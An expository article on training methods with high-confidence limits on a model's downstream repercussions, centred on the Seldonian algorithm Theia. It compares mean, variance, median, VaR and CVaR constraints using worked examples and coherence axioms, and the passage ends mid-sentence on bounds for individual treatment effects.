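# High-Confidence Limits on the Variance, Median and Conditional Value at Risk of a Model's Downstream Outcomes

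## How a training method can limit the average consequences of a model

People often use a machine-learning model's predictions to make decisions about others. A bank, for example, estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan to decide whether to lend, and the decision affects the applicant's savings for years. Ordinary training selects a model for accuracy and does not account for these effects. With a high-confidence limit, the user of the training method chooses a measurable consequence, a limit on it, and a small probability δ. The probability that the method returns a model that breaks the limit must then be at most δ.

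Most of the work on such limits concerns the average consequence. An average can stay the same while outcomes grow more erratic or a few people fare much worse, so researchers have also proposed limits on the variance (how widely outcomes spread), the median (the middle outcome) and the conditional value at risk, or CVaR (the average of the worst few percent of outcomes). The average is the simplest case, and methods for the other measures reuse most of its parts. *Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, introduced a classification algorithm called Theia that is a good example of the complete method for the average.

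### Repercussions and the limit on their mean

Theia's central quantity is the repercussion, R, a real number that someone can observe for each case after a model makes a prediction and a decision follows. Smaller values of R are better. In the running example of Weber and colleagues, a social media platform uses a classifier to help choose posts that will keep a user engaged. The repercussion could be the number of times the user later interacts with extremist content, or a sentiment score that stands in for political polarization.

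The platform already has a model in service, the behavior model β, and has recorded the feature vector X, the true label Y, β's prediction and the repercussion that followed for each case. The behavior model is stochastic, meaning that for a given x it assigns a probability to each possible prediction and draws one. The platform trained β, so it can look up those probabilities.

The platform now wants a new model, with parameters θ, that is as accurate as possible and whose repercussions are acceptable. Theia expresses the second wish as a repercussion objective:

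g(θ) = E[R | c(X,Y)] − τ

Here E[R | c(X,Y)] is the mean repercussion under the new model among cases that satisfy a condition c, such as belonging to an age group or having a particular political affiliation, and τ is the limit. The objective is zero or negative exactly when the mean stays within the limit. The platform might set τ to a fixed sentiment score, such as 0.3, or to the group's current average under β, so that the constraint means "no worse on average than now".

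Theia needs only the records, whereas earlier methods for this problem needed an explicit model of how predictions lead to consequences, such as a formula for how posts shift users' opinions. Such formulas are hard to write down and even harder to check.

### The guarantee, and the answer "No Solution Found"

Nobody can compute g(θ) exactly from a finite set of records, so the requirement has to be probabilistic. Write D for the data, a for the training algorithm and a(D) for whatever the algorithm returns. Theia is built to satisfy

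Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Algorithms with this property are called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced the name and first stated the guarantee in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), then gave a fuller account in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). A user who wants to rule out some behavior by adjusting the training objective must know a lot about the data and how the algorithm will respond. The Seldonian approach is meant to shift this burden to the algorithm's designer, who has to make the guarantee hold, while the user only has to define the behavior and choose δ. The *Science* paper gives examples from regression, classification and reinforcement learning. In 200 trials of one example, a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes,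 the algorithm never changed the treatment in a way that made low blood sugar more common.

The probability in the guarantee comes only from variation in the data, since whether a given model is acceptable is a fixed fact about that model. Thomas and colleagues explain that if someone drew many complete datasets and trained a model on each, at most about 100δ percent of the resulting models would be unacceptable.

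A Seldonian algorithm may return "No Solution Found" when no acceptable model exists or when there are too few records to show that one does. This answer always counts as acceptable because its g is defined as zero. An algorithm that always returned it would satisfy the guarantee without ever producing a model, so Weber and colleagues also prove that Theia is consistent. If an acceptable model exists with some margin to spare, the probability that Theia returns an acceptable model approaches one as the data grow. The proof assumes that similar models have similar costs and that a model's measured loss converges to its true loss.

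The guarantee covers all runs, including those that return no model, so δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable model. It isn't the probability that a returned model is unacceptable. For example, if every candidate the algorithm can reach is slightly unacceptable and δ is 0.1, the algorithm may still return a model in up to a tenth of runs, and all of those models will be unacceptable.

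Thomas and colleagues point out that returning "No Solution Found" works best where an existing model can stay in service. Keeping that model meets the limit automatically when τ is its current average, but when τ is an absolute target, the old model may already exceed it. The UMass Amherst tutorial page *Advanced Topics* notes two practical drawbacks. The basic algorithm of this family gives no reason for returning "No Solution Found", so the user cannot tell whether there was too little data or the requirement was impossible to meet. Another attempt also needs entirely new data for the final test, because repeated tests on the same records would give a bad model several chances to pass by luck.

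### How Theia reaches its answer

Theia first splits the records into two parts (60% and 40% in the experiments). It searches the first part for a candidate model π that is accurate and looks likely to pass the later test. It then uses the second part, which the search did not use, to estimate the candidate's mean repercussion and compute an upper bound U on g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Theia returns the candidate if U is at or below zero. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

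The guarantee depends only on the held-out test, however good or bad the search is. If Theia returns an unacceptable model, then g is above zero while U is not, so the upper bound is below the quantity it should cover. The bound is constructed so that this happens with probability at most δ. This requires the test records to be separate from those used in the search. If the search used the same records, it would favor candidates that happened to look good on them, and the bound would no longer hold at its stated level.

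Theia also accepts several constraints at once, each with its own δ, and a candidate must pass the test for every one. The theorem covers each constraint separately, but the same reasoning also limits the chance of returning a model that violates any of them. If a candidate violates one constraint, it passes that constraint's test with probability at most the constraint's δ, whatever happens in the other tests. With two constraints at δ = 0.1, the chance of returning a model that violates either is therefore at most 10%, not 20%.

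### Why weighted outcomes have the right mean

The difficult step is estimating the candidate's average consequences from the held-out records, because those records show only what happened after β's predictions. Running the candidate on the same people would produce new predictions but no new consequences, since nobody would have acted on those predictions.

Theia solves this with importance sampling, a standard tool for judging one decision rule with data from another (off-policy evaluation). It multiplies each recorded repercussion by the importance weight

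ρ = π(X, Ŷ) / β(X, Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the recorded prediction. The numerator is the probability that the candidate would have made that prediction for that person, and the denominator is the probability that β would. Outcomes of predictions that the candidate favors count for more, and outcomes of predictions that it avoids count for less.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of user, β predicts "will engage" with probability 0.8 and "will not" with probability 0.2. The mean repercussion is 5 after the first prediction and 1 after the second, so the average under β is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. A candidate that predicts "will engage" with probability 0.4 would have an average of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted average in the old records is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 × 1 = 2.6, which matches the candidate's average.

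The general proof is the same cancellation. In the average of ρR, each prediction ŷ occurs with probability β(x,ŷ) and carries the weight π(x,ŷ)/β(x,ŷ). The two β terms cancel, and π(x,ŷ) remains as the probability of each outcome, which is the definition of the mean under the candidate. The argument needs three conditions:

- Each model's prediction depends only on the features X.
- The repercussion depends on the person and the prediction, and not on which model made the prediction.
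- Every prediction that the candidate could make for a person has a nonzero probability under β. This is the overlap assumption.

Overlap is the condition that a designer can arrange, by using a classifier that gives every label some probability. Many classifiers do this, including neural networks with a softmax output layer. Without overlap, the records contain no outcomes for some predictions, and reweighting the records cannot supply them.

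The second condition should be questioned more often than it is. It is plausible for a loan, because the applicant's finances depend on the money and not on which model approved it. It is less plausible for the polarization example. If a new model changes what millions of users see at once, the effect of a post on one user may depend on what everyone else is reading, so the same prediction could have a different consequence under the new model.

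The method also assumes that the world stays the same between the collection of the data and the deployment of the new model. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, an earlier version of the paper in which the algorithm is called ELF, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) state this assumption and concede that it may be unnatural here. Long-term consequences take a long time to observe, so the records are old by the time they are complete.

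### Two upper bounds and what each assumes

An estimate with the right mean can still be far off in any one sample. Theia therefore adds a margin to the average, and offers two ways to compute it. Let m be the number of held-out cases that satisfy c, and let Z̄ be the average of their values of ρR − τ. The first bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

U = Z̄ + (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

It holds for every sample size and every shape of distribution, provided that each value of ρR − τ lies between known limits a and b. The second comes from Student's t-test:

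U = Z̄ + (s / √m) t

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. It is exact only if the average is normally distributed. For large samples the central limit theorem makes that roughly true.

Hoeffding's margin is much larger in practice, because it grows with the whole possible range of the weighted outcomes, while the t margin grows only with their observed spread. Suppose R lies between 0 and 1, the weights can reach 5, the weighted outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 400 cases are available at δ = 0.1. The range of ρR is then 5, so Hoeffding's margin is about 0.27, compared with about 0.03 for the t margin. Hoeffding's margin would need around 28,000 cases to match the t margin. Smaller probabilities under β widen Hoeffding's margin further by allowing larger weights. If β gives some prediction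 a probability of 0.01, a weight can reach 100.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if its bounds actually hold, and quasi-Seldonian if it relies on the t-test or similar approximations. They warn designers against calling a t-test method Seldonian on the mere assumption that the averages are normally distributed, since in real problems the averages are only approximately normal. Theia's theorem makes this assumption for its t-test version. The Hoeffding version is Seldonian, but all the reported experiments use the t-test.

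Large weights could make the approximation inaccurate. Weber and colleagues argue that weights do not multiply over a long sequence of decisions, because each case involves a single prediction. They add that a candidate far from β has large weights, which widen its margin and make it fail the test. They saw no such problem in their experiments. Their argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out the problem. A weight of 50 that applies to one case in ten thousand will usually be absent from a held-out sample of 400. The sample standard deviation is then too small, and if the rare case is a serious harm, so is the estimated mean.

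### The foster care and loan experiments

Weber and colleagues tested Theia on two problems. Each problem had two constraints, one for each of two groups, requiring the new model's mean repercussion in that group to be no worse than the average under β. They set δ to 0.1 for every constraint, ran 500 trials, and evaluated the models Theia returned on a larger dataset not used in training.

In the first experiment a classifier predicts whether a young person leaving foster care in the United States will have a full-time job. The features come from two real sources in the National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect, and the behavior model is a logistic regression. The job labels are not quite the original ones: according to Weber and colleagues in the 2022 version, the team resampled them so that employment would depend on race as well as on the other features. The repercussions are synthetic.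 A formula generates them:

R = −(wŶ + (1 − w) × noise)

Ŷ is 1 for a predicted job and 0 otherwise. The noise is normally distributed, with a mean of 2 for White youth and a mean of 1 and a wider spread for Black youth. The weight w (α in the paper) sets how much the prediction matters. The formula is based on the idea that a person with a predicted job is more likely to receive financial aid. Theia had access only to the values the formula produced, not to the formula itself.

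The noise in the formula has the same mean whatever the model predicts, so a group's average repercussion can change only with the share of the group for whom the model predicts a job. To keep each race's average no worse than before, the model must therefore predict a job for that race at least as often as β did. The main results use w = 0.9, so the repercussion depends mostly on the prediction.

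In those results, every model that Theia returned met both constraints, although a failure rate of 10% was permitted. The comparison methods were plain logistic regression and three established approaches to fairness (Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and an earlier quasi-Seldonian algorithm). They either failed both constraints every time or failed one and met the other only occasionally. The comparison is limited because none of these methods used the repercussions. Weber and colleagues explain that no existing method did the same job from records alone. The experiments also include no method that used the same weighted outcomes without the confidence margin, so they don't show how much of Theia's success is due to the margin.

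Theia began to return models with 3.1% of the available foster care data (a footnote says about 1.5%), and with 12.5% it returned one in about 90% of trials. In the 2022 version, it returned a model in 91% of trials with 4,096 cases and in none with fewer than 1,000. If 4,096 cases were 12.5% of the data, the full pool held about 33,000 records. With little data, Theia was about 90% accurate, slightly below the other methods, and the gap closed as the data grew. An added constraint kept its accuracy above 75% throughout. The 2022 version reported a larger gap at 1,000 cases, with Theia at 83% and the other methods above 90%.

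In tests with w ranging from 0 to 1, Theia never returned an unacceptable model, but as w fell, it returned models less often and accuracy dropped from 95% to 90%. This is because, in the formula, even a large change in predictions barely changes the mean when w is small. A candidate model then has to predict jobs for many more people, some of them wrongly, before the improvement can be distinguished from noise.

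The second experiment uses real financial records of 250,000 loan applicants. The classifier predicts whether a client will fall more than 90 days behind on a payment, and the two groups are defined by age. The repercussion, the effect on the client's financial well-being, is again simulated, with noise that differs between the age groups and a non-linear link to income, since extra money matters less to people who have more of it. The paper gives no formula for the repercussion. Theia began to return models with about 0.1% of the data, roughly 250 clients, and always returned one with 0.4%, roughly 1,000. Every returned model again met both constraints and was at least as accurate as those from the other methods.

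The loan experiment deliberately changes the link between predictions and repercussions after β has been in service and before Theia searches for its replacement. The theorems do not cover such a change. Theia's success is evidence that it can handle this particular shift, but readers cannot judge how severe the shift was without the formula.

### The proposal to limit more than the mean

Everything above concerns averages. In the main text, Weber and colleagues write that an appendix shows how Theia can enforce constraints on the variance, median or conditional value at risk (CVaR) of repercussions. The discussion is one short paragraph at the end of Appendix D, where they suggest that CVaR might suit risk-sensitive applications and the median might suit noisy data. They also say that Theia can be combined with methods that Yash Chandak and colleagues published in 2021, which use one model's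 records to bound several features of the outcome distribution under another. The 2022 version contains nearly the same paragraph, and neither version spells out the combined algorithm.

No experiment tests the proposal. Appendix H, which reports the full results for both problems, has only constraints on group means.

Part of the theory would still apply to the variance, median and CVaR. The proof that Theia rarely returns an unacceptable model requires only that U fall below g with probability at most δ, so any valid upper bound on one of these quantities could replace U in the held-out test. The consistency proof is more specific to the mean. It relies on averages of ρR converging to the true value, so it would need a new argument for each new quantity. Theia's experiments don't show how much data such bounds would require. The UMass Amherst tutorial lists confidence intervals for CVaR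 and variance among the field's open problems.

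## What the mean, variance, median and conditional value at risk each measure

Replacing the mean in a repercussion objective changes which models count as acceptable. The objective is still g(θ) = ψ(R) − τ, where ψ(R) can be any feature of the distribution of repercussions that the user wants to keep at or below τ. Each feature in this section depends only on the cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(r) = Pr(R ≤ r), the share of cases whose repercussion is at most r.

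### Definitions

The mean, μ = E[R], is the average over all cases. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(R) = E[(R − μ)²]

The variance is in squared units (squared dollars for a harm measured in dollars), so people often use its square root, the standard deviation σ.

Quantiles describe positions in the ordered list of outcomes. For p between 0 and 1, the p quantile is the smallest value that at least a fraction p of outcomes do not exceed:

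q(p) = min{r : F(r) ≥ p}

The median is q(0.5). More than one number can split the outcomes in half. If half of the cases have a harm of 0 and the other half a harm of 100, every number from 0 to 100 is a median. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) therefore treats the median as a set of numbers. A limit requires a single number, and the formula above gives the lowest one. In this example it is 0, which is the most lenient choice.

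The interquantile range is the difference between two quantiles, for example q(0.75) − q(0.25). Like the variance, it measures spread, but it does not change when outcomes beyond the two quantiles become more extreme.

Value at risk (VaR) is the finance term for a quantile of R, which in that setting would be the loss on an investment. VaR at level α is q(1 − α), so VaR at 5% is the 95% quantile. VaR at level α is at most τ exactly when no more than a fraction α of cases have a repercussion above τ.

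Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Many authors call it expected shortfall. Formally, it is the average of all the quantiles above 1 − α:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

When R varies continuously, this equals the average of all outcomes at or above the VaR. That shortcut fails for counts and scores, because many cases can tie at exactly the VaR, and an average over all of them covers more than the worst fraction α. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, count only as many of the tied cases as it takes to fill the fraction α. They prove that the result equals a formula that works for discrete and continuous outcomes alike:

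CVaR = inf over x of { x + E[(R − x)⁺] / α }

Here "inf" means the lowest value that any choice of x can give, and (R − x)⁺ is the amount by which R exceeds x, or zero if it does not. Raising x slightly increases the first term and reduces the second in proportion to the share of cases above x. The reduction is larger than the increase as long as more than a fraction α of cases lie above x, so the formula is lowest when x equals the VaR. Its value is then the VaR plus the average excess over the VaR among the worst fraction α of cases.

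### Three models compared

Suppose that R is a harm score from 0 to 100 and that a company can deploy any of three models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10 for everyone | 5 for 95% of people, 100 for 5% | 10 for 95% of people, 0 for 5% |
| Mean | 10 | 9.75 | 9.5 |
| Variance | 0 | about 429 | 4.75 |
| Median | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| q(0.75) − q(0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | 5 | 10 |
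| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 100 | 10 |

B is better than A on the mean and the median, but much worse on the variance and CVaR. D also ranks below A on variance, although nobody under D suffers more than 10 and one person in twenty suffers no harm.

VaR at 5% is only 5 for B, because exactly 5% of people have a harm above 5. At 4% it is 100. Such jumps are common with discrete outcomes, and they make a VaR limit sensitive to tiny changes in α. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR, by contrast, changes continuously with α for every distribution.

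B also shows why CVaR needs the careful definition. The worst tenth of its outcomes consists of the 5% of people at 100 and an equal number at 5, so CVaR at 10% is 52.5. The formula gives the same result when x is 5, the VaR at 10%: 5 + (0.05 × 95)/0.1 = 52.5. Averaging all outcomes at or above the VaR would instead give 9.75, because that includes everyone, and averaging only those strictly above it would give 100.

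### Limits on the mean and the variance

A limit on mean harm also limits total harm, since the total is the mean times the number of cases. But it allows small benefits to many people to offset severe harm to a few. Suppose model B replaces model A for 100 people. If 95 of them gain 5 points each and the other five lose 90 points each, the gains total 475 and the losses 450, so mean harm falls by 0.25 points. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger in an autonomous car would be happy to hear that its average behavior is not to crash. In the tutorial *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) describes reliance on averages as "common for objective, but foolish for constraints?"

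A limit on the variance is useful when people need to know what to expect. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) mention robots and self-driving cars, where designers try to reduce uncertainty for the people who deal with the machine directly. But the variance doesn't measure the level of harm, so a model that gives everyone 100 has a variance of zero. An outcome far below the mean also raises the variance as much as one equally far above it, which is why D scores worse than A.

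Adding the mean to a measure of spread accounts for the level of the outcomes, but the sum still penalizes unexpectedly good ones. A common choice is μ + λσ, where λ sets the weight on spread. This is 10 for A and 9.5 + 2.18λ for D, so a limit of 10 accepts A and rejects D whenever λ is above about 0.23. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with the mean plus the variance. One robot controller has outcomes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, where lower is better, and another has outcomes of 2, 2, 3 and 4. Any sensible person would choose the first, since the second is never better and is worse in one situation, yet the mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second.

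Rockafellar shows that, under mild conditions, the mean plus a measure of spread is never lower for a model that is worse in every case, provided that the measure never exceeds the distance from the mean to the worst outcome. The standard deviation fails this requirement for D, where σ is 2.18 and the distance is 0.5. The upper semideviation, which meets the requirement, is calculated like the standard deviation, except that every outcome below the mean counts as zero distance. For D it is 0.49, so the mean plus the semideviation is 9.99 for D, 10 for A and about 30 for B. A user who wants to discourage erratic harm without penalizing unusually good outcomes could therefore limit this sum instead of the variance.

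### Limits on the median and VaR

Almost half of the outcomes can change without affecting the median, as long as they stay on the same side of it. If a model gave 51% of people a harm of 5 and the other 49% a harm of 100, its median harm would be 5, and the model would satisfy a limit of 5 on the median.

The median's insensitivity to extreme values is useful when some of the data are wrong. Altschuler and colleagues study a setting in which each observation has a small probability ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of the true one. Their example is a survey of academic salaries in which some people misread the question, convert a currency incorrectly or hide what they earn. If the errors can take any value, nobody can estimate the true mean or variance, however large the sample. If salaries lie between zero and a million dollars and a tenth of the answers are wrong, the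 errors can move the mean by about $100,000. The median moves much less, because most salaries lie fairly close to it.

Corrupted data can bias even the median. If the errors occur at random and ε is 0.1, the median of the corrupted data can lie anywhere between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the true distribution. More data will not narrow that range. Altschuler and colleagues separate this bias from the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to √(ln(1/δ)/n) for n observations. The bias is larger if whoever corrupts the data can choose which records to replace after seeing the true values.

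Suppose that in model A, a clerk mistakenly enters a harm of 100 for 1% of people. The measured mean rises from 10 to 10.9, the variance from 0 to about 80, and CVaR at 5% from 10 to 28, but the median stays at 10. Chandak and colleagues recommend the median and other quantiles for online recommendation systems, whose data are noisy. For repercussions, though, the median can hide real extreme harms. In model B, 5% of people really do have a harm of 100, and the median is no more sensitive to them than to the clerk's mistakes. Someone who chooses a median limit has to believe that most extreme records are errors or have another way of dealing with the extreme harms.

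VaR measures a point in the tail rather than the middle, and it is easy to explain. It might mean, for example, that at most 5% of people may suffer more than τ. It best suits yes-or-no harms, such as whether a robot hits an obstacle. When harm comes in degrees, VaR doesn't measure how bad outcomes get beyond the threshold. Majumdar and Pavone compare costs of 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, to costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. VaR at 30% is 2 for the first set and 1.99 for the second, so a choice based on VaR would favor the set with a 20% chance of a ten billion cost. In *Expected Shortfall* (2001), Acerbi and Tasche describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases. They find it strange that risk managers ask for this figure most often, when the expected loss in those cases would be more natural.

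### Limits on CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% is the expected loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. CVaR at any level is at least as large as both the mean loss and the value at risk (VaR) at that level, which at 5% is the 95% quantile of the loss. So if CVaR at 5% is at most 10, the mean, the median and the 95% quantile are all at most 10. Chandak and colleagues name automated healthcare as a field where tail measures are more appropriate than the average.

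The limits that CVaR implies for everyone else can be very loose. A model that gives 95% of people no harm and the other 5% a harm of 10 has a CVaR of 10 at the 5% level, the same as A, which gives everyone 10. If a training method limits only CVaR, nothing in it keeps harm low among the 95% beyond what accuracy happens to require.

The choice of α matters as much as the choice of τ. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome. If a model gives 1% of people a harm of 100 and everyone else none, its CVaR is 100 at the 1% level, 20 at 5% and 5 at 20%, so a user with a limit of 10 would reject the model at 5% and accept it at 20%. The user has to choose the level by judging how rare a harm must be before they are willing to average it with milder ones.

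Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, argue that CVaR can hide large losses even within the tail. They construct a series of distributions in which one loss grows without limit while its probability shrinks just enough to keep CVaR constant. On the harm scale, for example, a model that gives 5% of people a harm of 20 and the rest none has a CVaR of 20 at the 5% level, and so does a model that gives 1% of people a harm of 100 and the rest none.

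Kou and Peng would replace CVaR with the median of the tail, which they call median shortfall. The median of the worst 5% is the 97.5% quantile, or VaR at 2.5%. Bad data affects it less than it affects an average. But median shortfall performs worse than CVaR on the two models just described. It is 20 for the model with the milder harm and 0 for the one in which 1% of people suffer a harm of 100. Kou and Peng acknowledge that median shortfall does not measure losses beyond its own threshold. They show that CVaR loses information too, but that is a weak reason to prefer median shortfall, which loses more information about the greatest harms.

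### The coherence axioms

The examples so far appeal to common sense one case at a time. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, tried to state in general what a sensible measure of risk must satisfy. They proposed four properties and called any measure that has them all coherent. Written for harms, where smaller is better, the properties are:

- Monotonicity. If R is at most R′ in every possible case, then ψ(R) ≤ ψ(R′).
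- Translation invariance. Adding a fixed harm c to every case adds c to the measure, so ψ(R + c) = ψ(R) + c.
- Positive homogeneity. Multiplying every harm by a positive number multiplies the measure by that number.
- Subadditivity. When each case involves two harms, the measure of their sum is at most the sum of their measures, ψ(R + R′) ≤ ψ(R) + ψ(R′).

Majumdar and Pavone explain these properties with an imaginary agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. If one robot always costs less than another, it should not need a larger deposit. A guaranteed extra cost of $100 should raise the deposit by $100, and a change of currency should change only the deposit's unit. Subadditivity means that the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.

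| | Monotonicity | Translation | Homogeneity | Subadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance | no | no | no | no |
| Mean plus λσ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Interquantile range | no | no | yes | no |
| Median, VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

(Majumdar and Pavone list the mean plus the variance as failing all four properties. It does satisfy translation invariance, because adding c to every case raises the mean by c and leaves the variance alone.)

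VaR fails subadditivity in an example from Acerbi and Tasche about two risky bonds that never default together. The same can happen with harms. Suppose a person faces two automated decisions, one on a loan and one on insurance. Each has a 3% chance of causing a harm of 100, and the two harms never happen to the same person. VaR at 5% is 0 for each decision, because each harms only 3% of people. For the two together it is 100, because they harm 6% of people. Two teams could each show that their own model meets a VaR limit of 0 while the combined system exceeds it. CVaR at 5% is 60 for each decision and 100 for the two together, which is less than the sum of 120.

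For a finite sample, the proof that CVaR always passes is short. Suppose we rank the cases by total harm and take the worst 5%. The loan harms in that set cannot add up to more than the worst 5% of loan harms, because those are the largest a set of this size could contain. The same is true of the insurance harms. The average total harm in the set is therefore at most the average of the worst 5% of loan harms plus the average of the worst 5% of insurance harms. Acerbi and Tasche used this argument for a sample in 2001 and gave the general proof a year later.

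According to Rockafellar, every coherent measure equals the highest mean R could have across some set of alternative probabilities for the same cases. For CVaR at level α, the set contains every reweighting that makes no case more than 1/α times as likely as before. A limit on CVaR at 5% therefore also limits the mean in any future population where no kind of case has become more than 20 times as common, as long as outcomes within each kind stay the same.

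### Objections to the axioms

Acerbi and Tasche defended the axioms and refused to call VaR a risk measure. They compared using it to reading the temperature from a barometer. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision later changed its guidelines for market risk from VaR to CVaR, in 2014.

The case is weaker outside finance, because three of the four axioms assume that harms can be added and multiplied. This makes sense for money, and Majumdar and Pavone explicitly assume that all costs are monetary. But many repercussions are ratings or sentiment scores, where 100 is worse than 10 but not obviously ten times worse. Squaring every score in the example keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes the mean to 100 for A and about 524 for B, so A now has the better mean. The median becomes 100 for A and 25 for B, which still favors B. Quantiles give the same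 ranking on any scale that preserves the order of outcomes, and for a purely ordinal score this advantage outweighs any objection based on an axiom.

Applying subadditivity also requires knowing what the sum refers to. Majumdar and Pavone describe a humanoid robot with one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do either task without the other, so it is hard to say what their separate risks would mean, and they leave open whether the axiom should apply. The same doubt arises if a platform records only one harm for each user. It never adds two harms together, so VaR's failure to satisfy subadditivity may not matter in practice.

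Other theorists have relaxed the axioms. Rockafellar also accepts measures "in the extended sense", which need not satisfy homogeneity, so doubling every harm may more than double the risk. Föllmer and Weber's 2015 survey, *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, treats these convex risk measures as generalizing the coherent ones. Kou and Peng drop subadditivity, and their main axiom covers only harms that rise and fall together, where one cannot offset the other.

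Kou and Peng add a statistical requirement called elicitability. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule, averaged over the outcomes, is lowest when the forecast equals the true quantity. Squared error is such a rule for the mean, and absolute error is one for the median, so anyone can compare two forecasts of either quantity on past data. Kou and Peng cite a 2011 result by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting that CVaR has no such rule. The formula for CVaR does not provide one, because the x that minimizes it is the VaR, while CVaR is the minimum itself. Under Kou and Peng's axioms, only the mean and median shortfall are elicitable. The requirement is reasonable for a regulator who has to judge between banks' forecasts, but it matters less for a held-out test, which needs a valid upper bound for one candidate model.

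Requiring coherence narrows the choice of measure only a little. The mean and the worst possible outcome are both coherent, though Rockafellar calls the mean "perhaps too 'feeble'" and the worst case very conservative. The axioms rule out μ + λσ as a measure of harm, but they allow a limit on the mean that accepts model B.

### Combining limits

Most people would probably rank D best, A second and B worst, but none of the four quantities alone gives that order. The mean puts B ahead of A, the median puts B first, the variance puts A ahead of D, and CVaR ties A with D. Half the mean plus half of CVaR at 5% does give that order, with 9.75 for D, 10 for A and about 55 for B. Rockafellar notes that a weighted average of coherent measures is coherent. Majumdar and Pavone recommend the whole family of weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, which includes this mixture because the mean is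 CVaR at α = 1.

Separate limits on the mean and on CVaR are easier to explain to the people affected, and the training method of Weber and colleagues already accepts several constraints at once. With both limits at 10, A and D pass and B fails. The choice between A and D can then be based on accuracy, whereas a limit of 9.8 on the mixture would allow only D.

If the mean, median or VaR is at most τ in every group, it is also at most τ in the whole population, but this may not be true of the variance or CVaR. If everyone in one group has a harm of 0 and everyone in another group of equal size has a harm of 20, each group has zero variance, but the two together have a variance of 100. For CVaR, consider one group in which everyone has a harm of 10 and another of equal size in which 2.5% of people have a harm of 20 and the rest have none. CVaR at 5% is 10 in each group but 12.5 in the two combined,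 because the worst 5% overall includes both the severe cases from one group and ordinary cases from the other. Majumdar and Pavone found the same effect over time, in a two-step decision whose CVaR was acceptable from every position at the second step but unacceptable at the start. A user who wants a variance or CVaR limit to hold for the whole population therefore has to impose it there directly, in addition to any limits for the groups.

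## What these limits do and do not promise to individual people

A limit on the mean, median, variance or CVaR concerns the list of outcomes that a model produces, regardless of which person has which outcome. A new model can improve the list while making most of the people on it worse off. Suppose that five people have these harms under the behavior model β and a candidate π:

| Person | Under β | Under π | Change |
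|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 | +1 |
| 4 | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | −50 |

All four measures are lower under π than under β, so π would meet any of the four limits if τ were set at β's level, even though four of the five people are worse off under π.

| | Under β | Under π | Difference | Same measure of the five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30 | 24.6 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
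| Median | 30 | 26 | −4 | +1 |
| Variance | 200 | 183.4 | −16.6 | 523.4 |
| Average of the worst fifth | 50 | 41 | −9 | +15 |

The last two columns agree only for the mean. The average of the differences (R under π minus R under β) equals the difference between the two averages, however the outcomes are paired. The other measures depend on the pairing. The worst-affected fifth here is person 1, who does not have the greatest harm under either model.

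A stricter limit on the distribution would not solve this. If the harms under π were 19, 29, 39, 49 and 0, each harm in the sorted list would be lower than its counterpart under β, but four people would still be worse off by 9 points each. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus (2022) makes the same point about distributions in general, replying to the economists Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, who hold that a policymaker should choose between the two distributions without needing to consider individual effects. That view is defensible when nobody has a special claim to their current outcome, and some people would accept π because it eliminates person 5's harm. But they would be accepting a trade between people that none of the four limits reveals.

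### What data can establish about individual effects

No one can observe both columns of the first table, because each person's outcome follows a prediction from only one model. Importance weights can recover the distribution of outcomes under π from β's records, but not which outcomes under π and β belong to the same person. Even unlimited data would not determine this pairing, so the joint distribution is not identified. For example, the two lists of harms would be the same if 10 became 0, 20 became 25, 30 became 26, 40 became 31 and 50 became 41, but only one person would be worse off.

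The data do set bounds. Andrey Kolmogorov posed the underlying mathematical problem and G. D. Makarov solved it in 1981, according to Fan and Park (2009), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, who developed estimators for the bounds. With F for the CDF of harm under each model, the bounds on the share of people who are worse off are

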